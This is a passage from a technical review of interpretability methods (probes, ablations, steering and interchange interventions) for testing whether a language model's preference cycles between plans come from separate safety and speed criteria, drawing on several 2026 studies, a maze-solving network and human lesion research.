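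A working safety probe shows that the network contains information about safety, which the model needs to answer "which plan is safer?" whether or not it prefers safe plans. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites a study of tool-using agents in which a probe detected the relevant state almost perfectly, but the model still failed to act on it.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation evaluative if it tracks how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it tracks some other property. A model could represent an ice cream as good, which is evaluative, or as cold, which is descriptive. A safety criterion has to be evaluative in a narrow way, tracking only how much a plan gains from its safety.

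*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three levels of evidence. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new examples of the kind the probe was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after the researcher deliberately changes the inputs that determine the quantity. It is steerable if editing the model's internal signal for the quantity changes behaviour as a real change in the quantity would. A direction that only represents how safe something is could score perfectly on the first two tests.

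The running example suggests some more specific tests. The table assumes the threshold rule with its threshold of 3.

| Change | If the direction only represents safety | If it carries safety's influence on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The safety gap widens from 2 to 4 | the difference in readings doubles | the reading goes from about zero to decisive |
| The prompt makes danger desirable, as for a film stunt | the reading stays the same | the reading reverses or disappears |
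| The question becomes which plan has the longer name | the reading may stay the same | the reading disappears |
| The researcher steers along the direction | the model changes its mind about which plan is safer | the choice changes, but the model still identifies the safer plan |

The first test can't separate the two columns if the model uses a weighted sum, because doubling the gap then also doubles safety's influence. The last test matters most because steering that makes a dangerous plan look safe may change the choice by giving an intact criterion false input.

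It also matters where the researcher reads the activations. A language model can't use later text when it processes earlier text, so its activations on the first plan can hold that plan's safety score but not the safety gap between the two plans. A criterion that compares two plans can appear only once the model is reading the second one. It may also have no single location. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026), Gemma-2-9B chose between options that promised pain or pleasure, and the effects of the interventions suggested that the relevant computation was spread over several attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

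### A direction trained on choices

Gilg and colleagues trained their probes on models' choices, without first naming any attribute. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, and the model picked one to carry out. The pool of 6,000 tasks included coding questions, mathematics problems, fiction and harmful requests. From these choices they estimated one utility score per task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the activations at the end of the prompt, using 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for setting the penalty on large weights and 1,000 for testing.

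| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe could reach such correlations by recognizing the type of task, for example if the model tends to prefer fiction tasks. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that summarizes what a text is about. The probes trained on the models' own activations did better, and their lead grew when the test topic was missing from the training data.

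Holding the tasks fixed and changing what the model prefers gives stronger evidence. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with benign ones on the same topics, added a response completing each task to the conversation, and read the probe at the end of the response. In Gemma's usual role as an assistant, the harmful responses scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones. When the prompt gave Gemma a cruel persona who enjoys suffering, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text encoder, the harmful responses scored lower in both cases, but the difference shrank from 3.23 to 1.01.

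We would expect this result from an evaluative direction, but the difference reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, it moved towards zero without crossing it. The text encoder's readings can reverse too, as they did for true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie.

A smaller change to the prompt gave similar results in both models. Gilg and colleagues wrote a ten-sentence biography for the model and varied one sentence to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the task on that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

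They then steered Gemma by adding the direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it on the other's, running every pair in both orders. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at the most negative strength (6% of the average size of the activations) and about 99% of the time at the equivalent positive strength. A random direction of equal size had no effect. They picked the displayed range of strengths after seeing the results, which makes the exact endpoints somewhat favourable but can't account for a swing this large.

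An earlier write-up of the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported only a weak causal effect. The size of the effect depends heavily on the details of the intervention. In Gemma, the probe generalized best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23 and had little effect outside layers 17 to 26. In a small trial on Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than Gemma's did, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874 at the layers compared. Yet steering moved Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering didn't help.

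The direction was trained only on the ordinary assistant, but it also steered Gemma's choices under six other personas, on average from about 5% to 95%. Its predictions of the cruel persona's utilities correlated with the real ones at 0.243, even though that persona's utilities were negatively correlated with the assistant's.

Gilg and colleagues conclude, with good evidence, that Gemma has an evaluative representation that influences its choices, but they don't claim it is the only one. Removing the direction hardly changes Gemma's choices, and they acknowledge that steering might partly work by making a task more salient.

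### Margins between values

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) addresses the question of several criteria more directly, because it starts from named values such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. Its requests put two values in conflict without naming them. In one, the user asks for a glowing review of a cafe they haven't visited. Another model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the outcome to predict was the difference between the two scores.

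Each value i gets a potential Pᵢ, and the predicted balance between two values is the margin

mᵢⱼ = Pᵢ − Pⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ)ᵀ A h

The list h contains the (rescaled) activations, A extracts one or more dimensions that all values share, and λᵢ, the loading of value i, measures how strongly that value depends on each dimension. With one dimension, every conflict uses the same axis, and pairs of values differ only in the gap between their loadings.

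To estimate the loadings, Che and Wu first fitted a direction to each pair of values in their data. They then extracted the dimensions these directions shared and chose loadings whose differences reproduced the directions as closely as possible. The loadings can then be used to compose a direction for a pair that was not in the data. For example, if the data cover honesty against helpfulness and harmlessness against helpfulness, the loadings also give a direction for honesty against harmlessness.

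In five models, composed directions distinguished responses that violated the stated priority from those that respected it with an average score of 0.69 to 0.81. This score is the probability that the method ranks a random violation above a random non-violation, so 0.5 is chance. Composition worked nearly as well as fitting a direction directly to the pair of values when one of them was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well when both were protective values such as fairness and privacy. With only ten pairs to learn from, the method reversed the direction for honesty against privacy in Qwen2.5-14B, and did so again in 88% of resampled datasets.

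A second dimension changed the scores by at most 0.017, but in four of the five pairs tested, a value conflicted with helpfulness or autonomy. A single axis running from "do what the user wants" to "hold back" would explain most of this, so the result doesn't show that the models represent all their values on one scale. In some models, the directions for conflicts between protective values were almost perpendicular to the shared axis, so one dimension describes those conflicts poorly.

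Che and Wu also steered Qwen2.5-7B along composed directions for eight pairs of values. Switching from negative to positive steering moved the balance between the two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 59.0 points for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random directions. The composed directions clearly influence the model's behaviour, but each is the shared axis of the other pairs, and the loadings determine only which way to steer along it. Steering along such an axis shifts the potential of every value that has a loading on it, so it can't control one criterion separately.

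There is a further limitation for the study of cycles. For any three values i, j and k at one fixed internal state,

mᵢⱼ + mⱼₖ + mₖᵢ = (Pᵢ − Pⱼ) + (Pⱼ − Pₖ) + (Pₖ − Pᵢ) = 0.

A cycle needs all three margins to be positive, but the three sum to zero because each is a difference between two potentials. Adding dimensions doesn't change this.

The model can still cycle across prompts, because each conflict produces its own activations. Suppose honesty, privacy and autonomy have loadings of 1, 0 and −1 on a single axis, and the margin in each conflict is the difference in loadings times the activation along that axis. If the activation is +1 on the prompts about honesty against privacy and privacy against autonomy, honesty beats privacy and privacy beats autonomy, each by 1. If it is −1 on the prompt about autonomy against honesty, autonomy wins by (−1 − 1) × (−1) = 2. The cycle comes from the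 change in activation between prompts, so it can't be detected from the loadings alone, which stay the same.

### Why one score yields one direction

Fitting utilities like those of Gilg and colleagues removes the cycle even earlier, before anyone looks inside the network. If a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 80% of the time, the scores that best fit these choices are equal for all three options. A probe trained on those scores learns to score X, Y and Z equally.

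Even when there is no cycle, a probe trained on a single target can't show how many criteria produced it. Suppose the network stores speed along one direction and safety along a perpendicular one, and the fitted utility is 2 × speed + safety. The probe will then learn a direction made of two parts speed and one part safety, and it will predict the utility perfectly. A network with a single evaluator that stored only the total along that same direction would produce the same probe and the same correlation on new plans. Steering along this direction would also favour the chosen plan in both networks.

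Removing the first direction and training another probe on what is left may not reveal the second criterion. When Gilg and colleagues did this repeatedly in Gemma, new directions kept predicting utilities for familiar kinds of task, but their accuracy on unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. The researchers attribute the later directions to facts about particular topics.

This procedure can miss a second criterion. In the example, removing the probe's direction leaves the combination speed − 2 × safety. If speed and safety are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of this remainder with the utility is proportional to 2 × 1 − 1 × 2, which is zero. The second probe would find nothing useful, even though the network had two separate quantities. Failing to find a second utility direction is therefore not evidence for a single evaluator.

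### One probe per attribute

The solution is to give each attribute its own target. The researcher can generate all 81 plans with speed and safety scores from 1 to 9, then train the safety probe on pairs of equally fast plans and the speed probe on pairs of equally safe plans. If each probe works on the difference between the two plans' activations, anything that depends only on the attribute they share largely cancels. Maiya, Liu and colleagues used differences between contrasting prompts in a similar way to obtain more accurate preferences from models acting as judges (*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*). For options described in ordinary prose, value ladders can supply the pairs.

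The cyclic triples have to stay out of this training set. In the running example, the speed and safety scores of each plan in the cycle add up to 11, so a probe that measures speed and flips the sign would predict safety perfectly on these plans. Excluding all eight plans in the grid whose scores sum to 11 still leaves 260 training pairs for each attribute. The researcher should also choose the layer, the method and the steering strength without using the triples. Otherwise they may select a direction because it breaks the cycle, and then count the broken cycle as a finding.

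It is also better to avoid prompts that tell the model to value safety. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed two mean-difference directions for each of ten human values, one from responses to ordinary user questions and one from responses under an instruction to prioritize the value. The two directions overlapped only in part, and the part specific to the instruction made models more compliant with instructions in general, even in translation. A safety direction found with such prompts might therefore control obedience as well as safety.

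Each probe then needs testing on the other attributes. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) show what can go wrong without this step. They used mean differences to compute directions for moral, grammatical and economic value. The directions passed their specificity check, which confirmed that they didn't pick up the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather.

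Cho and colleagues then used 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings on the two directions correlated at up to 0.75. Immoral content lowered the grammar reading, but bad grammar had little or no effect on the moral reading. A direction can therefore pass tests on irrelevant attributes and still respond to the other criterion being tested.

The fault lay at least partly in the model, not just in the measuring method. When Cho and colleagues asked the same model to rate the sentences, its moral and grammatical ratings had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children. When a speed probe responds to safety, the researcher should therefore ask the model to rate the plans' speed. If those ratings also shift with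 safety, the model itself mixes the two and may not have separate criteria for them.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, with one probe per value in each of six models. They then tested every probe on the texts for every value. Probes gave higher readings on their own value's texts than on the others. But the training labels rated how relevant a passage was to the value, so the courage probe, for example, may detect the topic of courage and not approval of it.

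Their steering results raise the same doubt. Steering along a value's direction changed the models' decisions. It also changed whether they judged an event to be related to that value, though not how they interpreted abstract descriptions. The decisions could therefore have changed because the models read the situation differently, a possibility the last test in the table is meant to exclude.

If two probes interfere with each other, it may seem natural to subtract their overlap. Han and colleagues do this with their value vectors, using the formula

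v′ = v − (v · u / u · u) u,

which removes from v everything that points along u. For probes, this can make matters worse. In the earlier example with two activations, the safety probe has weights (1, −1) and reads safety exactly, while a probe for length has weights (0, 1). Subtracting the overlap turns the safety probe into (1, 0), which responds to length as well as safety.

For the same reason, the angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they measure different things. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe for each persona. The probes' weights were nearly perpendicular on average, yet each probe predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity of the personas' utilities would suggest. A better test is to compare the two probes' readings on plans where speed and safety vary independently.

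Before any intervention, the researcher applies the probes to X, Y and Z. From X to Y to Z, the safety probe's output should rise and the speed probe's output should fall, both in equal steps. If the model has read both plans, the researcher can also look for a signal that is close to zero for the two small safety gaps and large for X against Z. That signal is a better candidate for the safety criterion than the probe that reads the scores.

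## Removing one criterion from the network

Once researchers have a candidate for the safety criterion, they can test it by removing it and offering the model X, Y and Z again. If the cycle depends on that criterion, the model should now rank the three options by speed. But every method of removal also disturbs something else in the network, and that damage alone can stop the cycle.

### Ways to remove something

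Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero may be an unusual output for the component, and later layers may depend on its usual output. Suppose a component outputs 3 plus a term for how strongly safety favours the first plan, and later layers subtract the constant 3. Zeroing the component removes the safety term, but the later layers still subtract 3, so the model favours whichever plan is listed second. If the experimenter lists the pairs in rotation (A then B, B then C, C then A), a strong enough bias of this kind produces a cycle by itself.

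Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which preserves the 3. The prompts need to put the safer plan first as often as second, because otherwise the average includes a constant bias towards one position.

An average can still be a poor substitute for some prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the replacement value as a dose and plots the doses that zero ablation and mean ablation deliver in each case. Some fall outside the range the network normally produces. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside networks, describes an alternative called optimal ablation, which starts from the mean and adjusts the replacement value by gradient descent to worsen the network's predictions as little as possible. In an experiment on cycles, the researcher should fit this value on other prompts, because a value fitted to the triple could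 reproduce part of the behaviour under test.

Removal by projection acts on a direction instead of a component. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

For example, if h = (5, 5) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the reading along u is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7u from h gives h′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along u is zero. This leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged, but it also changes any other quantity that the network stores partly along u.

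The steering formula that Che and Wu use includes projection as a special case:

h′ = h + (α − u · h)u.

This sets the reading to a chosen value α. Setting α to 0 is removal by projection, and setting it to the average reading is mean ablation of a single direction. The average is often the better choice when the criterion is safety. If the reading equals the safety score, which runs from 1 to 9, both α = 5 and α = 0 remove the differences between plans. An α of 5 makes every plan look moderately safe, but an α of 0 makes every plan look more dangerous than any the model has encountered, which might also make it refuse to choose.

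### What each removal predicts

Suppose that the intact model follows the threshold rule of the running example 90% of the time on every pair.

| Intervention | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | cycle |
| Remove safety | 90% | 90% | 10% | ranking X, Y, Z |
| Remove speed | 50% | 50% | 90% | two ties, Z over X |
| Moderate general damage | 60% | 60% | 60% | weaker cycle |
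| Severe general damage | 50% | 50% | 50% | no preferences |

The rows for safety and speed give numbers for the predictions from the first section. If safety had its own evaluator, removing speed would give the ranking Z, Y, X instead of two ties.

General damage pulls all three rates towards 50%, but it doesn't explain a rate moving from 90% to 10%. Even if damage reset each preference at random, the model would end up with the ranking X, Y, Z only one time in eight. It would end up with some ranking three times in four, so the disappearance of a cycle alone is very weak evidence that a criterion was removed. A chain of five plans with the same spacing is a stricter test, because removing safety should reverse exactly six of the ten preferences, those with a safety gap of 4 or more, and leave the four between neighbours unchanged.

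Collapse into indifference is much weaker evidence, and a single measure of intransitivity can hide the difference. One such measure is the sum of the log-odds of the three choices around the cycle. This sum is zero if the model gives each plan a score and the log-odds are differences between scores. In the table, it is 6.6 for the intact model, 2.2 after removing the safety criterion, and 1.2 after moderate general damage, so by this measure general damage looks more successful than removing the criterion.

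*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses the same sum in a training penalty, but adds a second term that applies when a comparison has a correct answer and the model doesn't favour it by a set margin. A model therefore can't satisfy both terms by becoming indifferent. An ablation study needs a similar safeguard, and the simplest is to report all three rates.

The two removals also differ in how complete they have to be. In the gain experiment, safety stops deciding between X and Z once its gain falls below 0.75, so removing just over a quarter of the safety signal breaks the cycle. Speed is harder to test because, under the threshold rule, any remaining speed signal still decides between neighbours. The predicted ties therefore appear only if the removal is nearly total.

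### Controls for damage

The usual control is to remove a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with responses that "derail", and ran the experiment once on each half of the test items. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 derailed responses in the first half and 23 in the second.

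Gilg and colleagues got the opposite result when they removed their preference direction from Gemma-3-27B. The model's most common choice stayed the same on 98% to 99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing random directions had more effect, with the choice staying the same on only 75% to 96% of pairs. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, and that removing a random direction disrupts some of them. They also say that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to have much effect, but that fits badly with the larger effect of removing random directions.

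Part of the answer may be that the random directions removed more from the activations. The projection formula rescales every direction to length 1, so a direction's original length has no effect. The amount removed is the reading u · h. For a random direction in 5,376 dimensions, this is typically about 1/73 of the total length of the activations. It can be smaller for a fitted probe if fitting steers the probe away from large components that don't help predict preferences. Random controls should therefore match the safety direction in how far they move the activations.

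*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) gives useful pass criteria for a related experiment. It ablates sparse-autoencoder features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences and compares the effect with that of ablating an equal number of random features. On ungrammatical sentences, the targeted ablation must have a significantly larger effect than the random one. On well-formed sentences, its effect must be small and not significantly different from that of the random one. For the plans, removing safety should change choices that safety decides but not choices between equally safe plans. Too few trials can also make a difference non-significant, so the limit on the size of the effect matters more than the significance test.

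Another control is to remove an unrelated attribute, which can help show whether a move towards 50% comes from general damage. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. The models in the study preferred to match an item with its associated cultural identity. Cutting the link from that identity to the item in selected attention heads moved the preference towards 50% in every model, while cutting the link from the other identity never reduced it. General damage would be expected to weaken the preference in both cases. In the running example, the researcher could give all three plans the same cost and remove the direction for cost, which should leave the cycle intact.

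After the removal, the model should also perform as well as before on other tasks. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed a direction through which a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. In all 19 instruction-tuned models, at most 14% of the influence remained. But the removal changed some answers to questions asked on their own, because the direction carried part of the model's general tendency to say yes or no.

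The same removal made some models worse at predicting ordinary text. The damage tended to be greater when the removed direction aligned more closely with the dominant direction of the model's activations on such text (a rank correlation of 0.73), and skipping the removal at the first token avoided most of it. None of the paper's measurements predicted the change in scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. A researcher should therefore check both text prediction and test scores, because one doesn't reliably predict the other.

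### Does the model still know which plan is safer?

The most specific control is to ask the model, while the ablation is active, which plan is safer. This separates its ability to identify the safer plan from the effect of safety on its choices.

| Which plan is safer? | Does safety affect choices? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | valuation removed, perception kept |
| Wrong or guessing | No | information about safety lost |
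| Correct | Yes | removal failed, or something compensated |
| Wrong or guessing | Yes | the question and the choice use different information |

The last row also gives a reason for caution about the first. A network may hold several copies of the safety scores, and the model could answer an explicit question correctly from a copy that the choice never uses, even though the ablation had cut off the information to the criterion. The researcher can reduce this risk by checking that a probe can still read the scores just before the layers where the model compares the plans. A single evaluator that lost only its weight on safety would also produce the result in the first row, so this result supports a separate criterion more than a separate evaluator.

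### The maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in an early study of competing goals, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They examined a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in a maze. Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, supervised the project. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five-square region at the top right of the maze. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

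Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended partly on distance. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the two diverged, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there.

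Mini and colleagues then computed a "cheese vector" for each maze by running the network with and without the cheese and taking the difference in activations at one layer. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test on 100 mazes. Adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the attraction. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

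The researchers found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the subtraction may not have removed the network's preference for cheese. They computed the vector with the network at its starting square, so subtracting it there leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. On other squares the match is only approximate, and in at least one maze the two interventions led to different behaviour. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, as one would expect if it represents the presence of cheese at that position rather than a preference for cheese.

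The network also stored the cheese's position redundantly, and 11 of the 128 channels at that layer tracked it. When the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They could also steer the network towards a chosen spot by editing these channels, but never as effectively as by moving the cheese, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese's position too.

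In the same year, Turner and several of the same researchers steered language models by adding vectors to their activations. The removal experiments from 2026 described above also used language models. The maze study could not test for cycles because it had only two destinations, and a cycle needs at least three options.

### When the network compensates

Redundancy can hide a real criterion, because later components can make up for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts the classic case, a circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. When researchers ablated the attention heads that supply the name, backup heads took over and heads that normally oppose the name had less effect. Rushing and Nanda traced some self-repair to the step that rescales activations between layers, which can enlarge the signals that remain.

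Suppose the running example has a main safety component and a backup that acts only when the main one is inactive. Removing either one alone leaves the cycle intact, because the other still applies the safety criterion. A researcher who removes one component at a time would therefore conclude that safety does not contribute to the cycle, even though removing both would turn the cycle into the ranking X, Y, Z.

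Testing every combination of components is rarely possible. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs, because the components' effects may not simply add up. With 20 components, that is more than a million runs per prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a shortcut that needs only about 40 runs for 20 components. It removes the main components first, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining component has grown. The method recovered the known backup heads in the circuit for names and was also tested on eight models from six other families. The paper also shows that measuring components one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

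Reading the model's choice at intermediate layers can also reveal compensation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) used a similar method on models that make predictions from tables of data, comparing the prediction available immediately after an ablated layer with the final one. In some cases the immediate prediction was much worse but the final one had hardly changed, although damage to early layers of one model usually lasted through to the final prediction. If the preference for Z over X disappears right after the ablation and returns by the last layer, the removed component carried safety's influence, and something later in the network restored it.

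This restoring process may be part of the network's normal operation rather than a special response to damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct the output of earlier layers several times on nearly every token, even without ablation. An ablation can therefore remove a correction instead of a criterion. If the removed component normally suppresses the safety criterion, removing it acts like increasing that criterion's gain, and the ranking Z, Y, X could replace the cycle.

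For projections, the simplest remedy is to repeat the removal wherever the network might write the quantity again. *From Behavior to Mechanism* found its direction at layer 40 but projected it out at all 80 layers for this reason. Some responses still derailed. Repeating the removal also increases the risk of general damage, so the random controls have to cover the same layers.

### When one removal affects two criteria

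The opposite problem arises when two criteria share part of a direction. Let u and v be directions of length 1 whose readings on each plan equal its safety and speed scores, and let c = u · v be their overlap. Projecting out v removes speed, but it also changes the safety reading from

safety to safety − c × speed.

In the running example, speed falls by 2 at each step from X to Y to Z while safety rises by 2. After the removal, the apparent safety gap is therefore 2 + 2c between neighbours and 4 + 4c between X and Z.

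| Overlap c | Gap between neighbours | Gap between X and Z | Result of removing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | three ties |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | two ties, Z over X |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | ranking Z, Y, X |

With an overlap of 0.5, a criterion that responds only to wide gaps produces a full ranking and looks like an evaluator. With an overlap of −0.3, the network appears to have had no safety criterion. Removing safety gives the ranking X, Y, Z for any overlap above −1, so we can't tell from the triple whether the removal also distorted speed.

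Pairs of options that differ on only one attribute can show whether removing that criterion also changed another. Suppose two plans are equally safe, with speeds of 9 and 3. If removing speed leaves safety unchanged, the model should choose between them at random. But with an overlap of 0.5 between the two criteria, the slower plan appears 3 points safer after the removal, and the model picks it.

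This kind of interference occurs in real models. Cho and colleagues found that moral content distorts some models' judgements of grammar. When they ablated the models' value directions, judgements of grammar and economic value improved. Removing the safety criterion could likewise make a model better at judging speed. An improvement is as much a sign of mixed criteria as a decline, so the researcher should test the model's judgements of both safety and speed after each removal.

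### Lesions and new cycles

Removing a criterion can also create cycles. The evidence comes from people with brain damage, the closest human equivalent of an ablated network, although no one chose the location of the damage to test a hypothesis about criteria.

In *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017) asked 31 people with epilepsy and damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to choose between candy bars. On average, 6.1% of their triples of bars were intransitive, compared with 2.8% for healthy people and 3.4% for people with epilepsy and damage elsewhere. Among the 16 patients with usable scans, those with more damage tended to make more intransitive choices.

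When the same people picked the larger of two numbers, all three groups averaged 1% or less. Like the question about the safer plan, this suggests that the patients could still make comparisons. But Enkavi and colleagues acknowledge that the number task was much easier, so the patients may simply have had trouble with difficult choices. A question about safety should therefore be about as hard as the choice it accompanies.

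Earlier studies had found more cyclic choices after damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area whose activity tracks how much people value things. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether these choices reflected cyclic preferences. Thirteen people with such damage chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. They picked the option lower in their own overall ranking 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. People with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe did so nearly as often, at 9.1%.

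The participants also faced some pairs 15 times each. None of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage (one for each of 13 people on each of three kinds of option) showed a significant violation of the triangle inequality. Yu and colleagues conclude that the damage made preferences more variable but not intransitive. That is probably right, although a person who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each would also satisfy the triangle inequality. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* describes the effects of this kind of damage on consistency as small and not always present.

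The same thing can easily happen in a network. If an ablation reduces how often a model follows its ranking from 95% to 80%, the rate of cycles in single answers rises from about 5% to 16%, even though no majority preference changes.

Removing a component could also create a stable cycle. Suppose a model scores options by adding speed to twice safety, which ranks them Z, Y, X, and has a backup safety component that responds only to safety gaps of 3 or more. If the researcher removes the main safety component, speed decides between neighbours and the backup decides between X and Z, which produces the cycle in the running example. The researcher should therefore apply every ablation to control triples that don't cycle as well as to the one that does.

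### Has anyone done the full experiment?

A limited search found no study that removes a criterion from a model with a measured preference cycle. The necessary parts exist separately. Chawla and colleagues found cycles in models whose activations anyone can edit. Gilg and colleagues removed a preference direction from a similar model, but they had fitted that direction to a single utility score per task, so it can't separate one criterion from another.

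A first version could compare 24 conditions: the intact model, the separate removal of safety, speed and cost, and 20 random removals. With three pairs and the 16 combinations of order, labels and wording used earlier, one triple would need 1,152 prompts, plus another 1,152 for the question about the safer plan. Finding a removal that works is the harder part, because taking out one direction barely affected Gemma's choices. The experiment would probably have to remove several directions or components for each criterion, and a larger removal makes it harder to rule out general damage.

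## Steering a criterion and swapping its value

Changing a plan's internal safety score gives more predictions to test than removing the safety criterion does, because each new score implies its own set of choices, while removal implies only one new ranking. Researchers can change the score by steering or with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the one the network computes on another input.

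### Adding safety and scaling it

Let u be a direction of length 1 whose reading, u · h, equals a plan's safety score. Additive steering raises that reading by a fixed amount a on the tokens that describe the plan:

h′ = h + au.

Scaling multiplies the reading by a gain g:

h′ = h + (g − 1)(u · h)u.

The table gives the predictions for the running example, where the speeds stay at 9, 7 and 5 and the threshold is 3.

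| Intervention | Internal safety of X, Y, Z | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6 | cycle |
| Add 2 to every plan | 4, 6, 8 | cycle |
| Add 2 to X | 4, 4, 6 | ranking X, Y, Z |
| Add 2 to Y | 2, 6, 6 | ranking Y, Z, X |
| Add 2 to Z | 2, 4, 8 | ranking Z, X, Y |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | ranking X, Y, Z |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 3, 6, 9 | ranking Z, Y, X |

Adding 2 to every plan leaves the differences between plans unchanged, so it should not affect any choice. Adding 2 to X alone narrows the gap between X and Z from 4 to 2. Speed then decides between them in favor of X, and the cycle becomes the ranking X, Y, Z. If the researcher raises the amount in small steps, the choice between X and Z should flip just above 1, and the other two choices should never flip. Scaling should produce the same sequence as emphasis in the prompt, with the cycle at gains from 0.75 up to 1.5.

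All these predictions hold only if the reading rises linearly with the safety score and the network uses that direction when it compares plans. Adding safety to one plan also requires the network to store each plan's score on that plan's own tokens. At a later position, where the network has already computed the gap between the scores, adding a fixed amount favours whichever plan comes first (or second, if the sign is reversed), which looks like position bias. Scaling works in both places because multiplying both scores by g also multiplies the gap by g.

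The uniform addition tests whether the network compares safety scores by their difference. Suppose it uses ratios instead, and picks the safer plan only if its score is at least 2.5 times the other's. The ratios are 2 for X and Y, 1.5 for Y and Z, and 3 for X and Z, so this rule produces the same cycle. Adding 2 to every plan's score lowers the ratio for X and Z to 2, which breaks the cycle, while scaling the scores changes no ratios and so no choices. The difference rule predicts the opposite for both interventions.

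A uniform addition can also change choices because the network responds more strongly to an edit in one place than in another. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, studied a similar problem in small models that read two facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and answered a question about one of them. Shu derived that a small edit shared by all conditions does not change which fact the model selects if the model is equally sensitive to it in every condition, but in practice the sensitivities differed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same vector at the same strength had opposite effects on selection in two prompt formats with different answer words. A safety direction therefore needs recalibrating for each format.

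### Why a general preference direction proves little

In the table, adding 2 to any one plan moves that plan to the top and leaves the others in the cycle's order. Anything else that makes a plan attractive enough has the same effect. If the plan is X, it now beats Z, the only plan that used to beat it, while the choice between Y and Z stays the same. This happens whatever caused the cycle, so a cycle that came from a preference for certain labels would break in the same way.

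Gilg and colleagues controlled nearly all of Gemma's choices with a single preference direction. They could presumably have used it to break any cycle in the model, but they would have learned nothing about where the cycle came from. The directions in *Constitutional Value Potentials* are only a little more specific, because each shifts several values at once.

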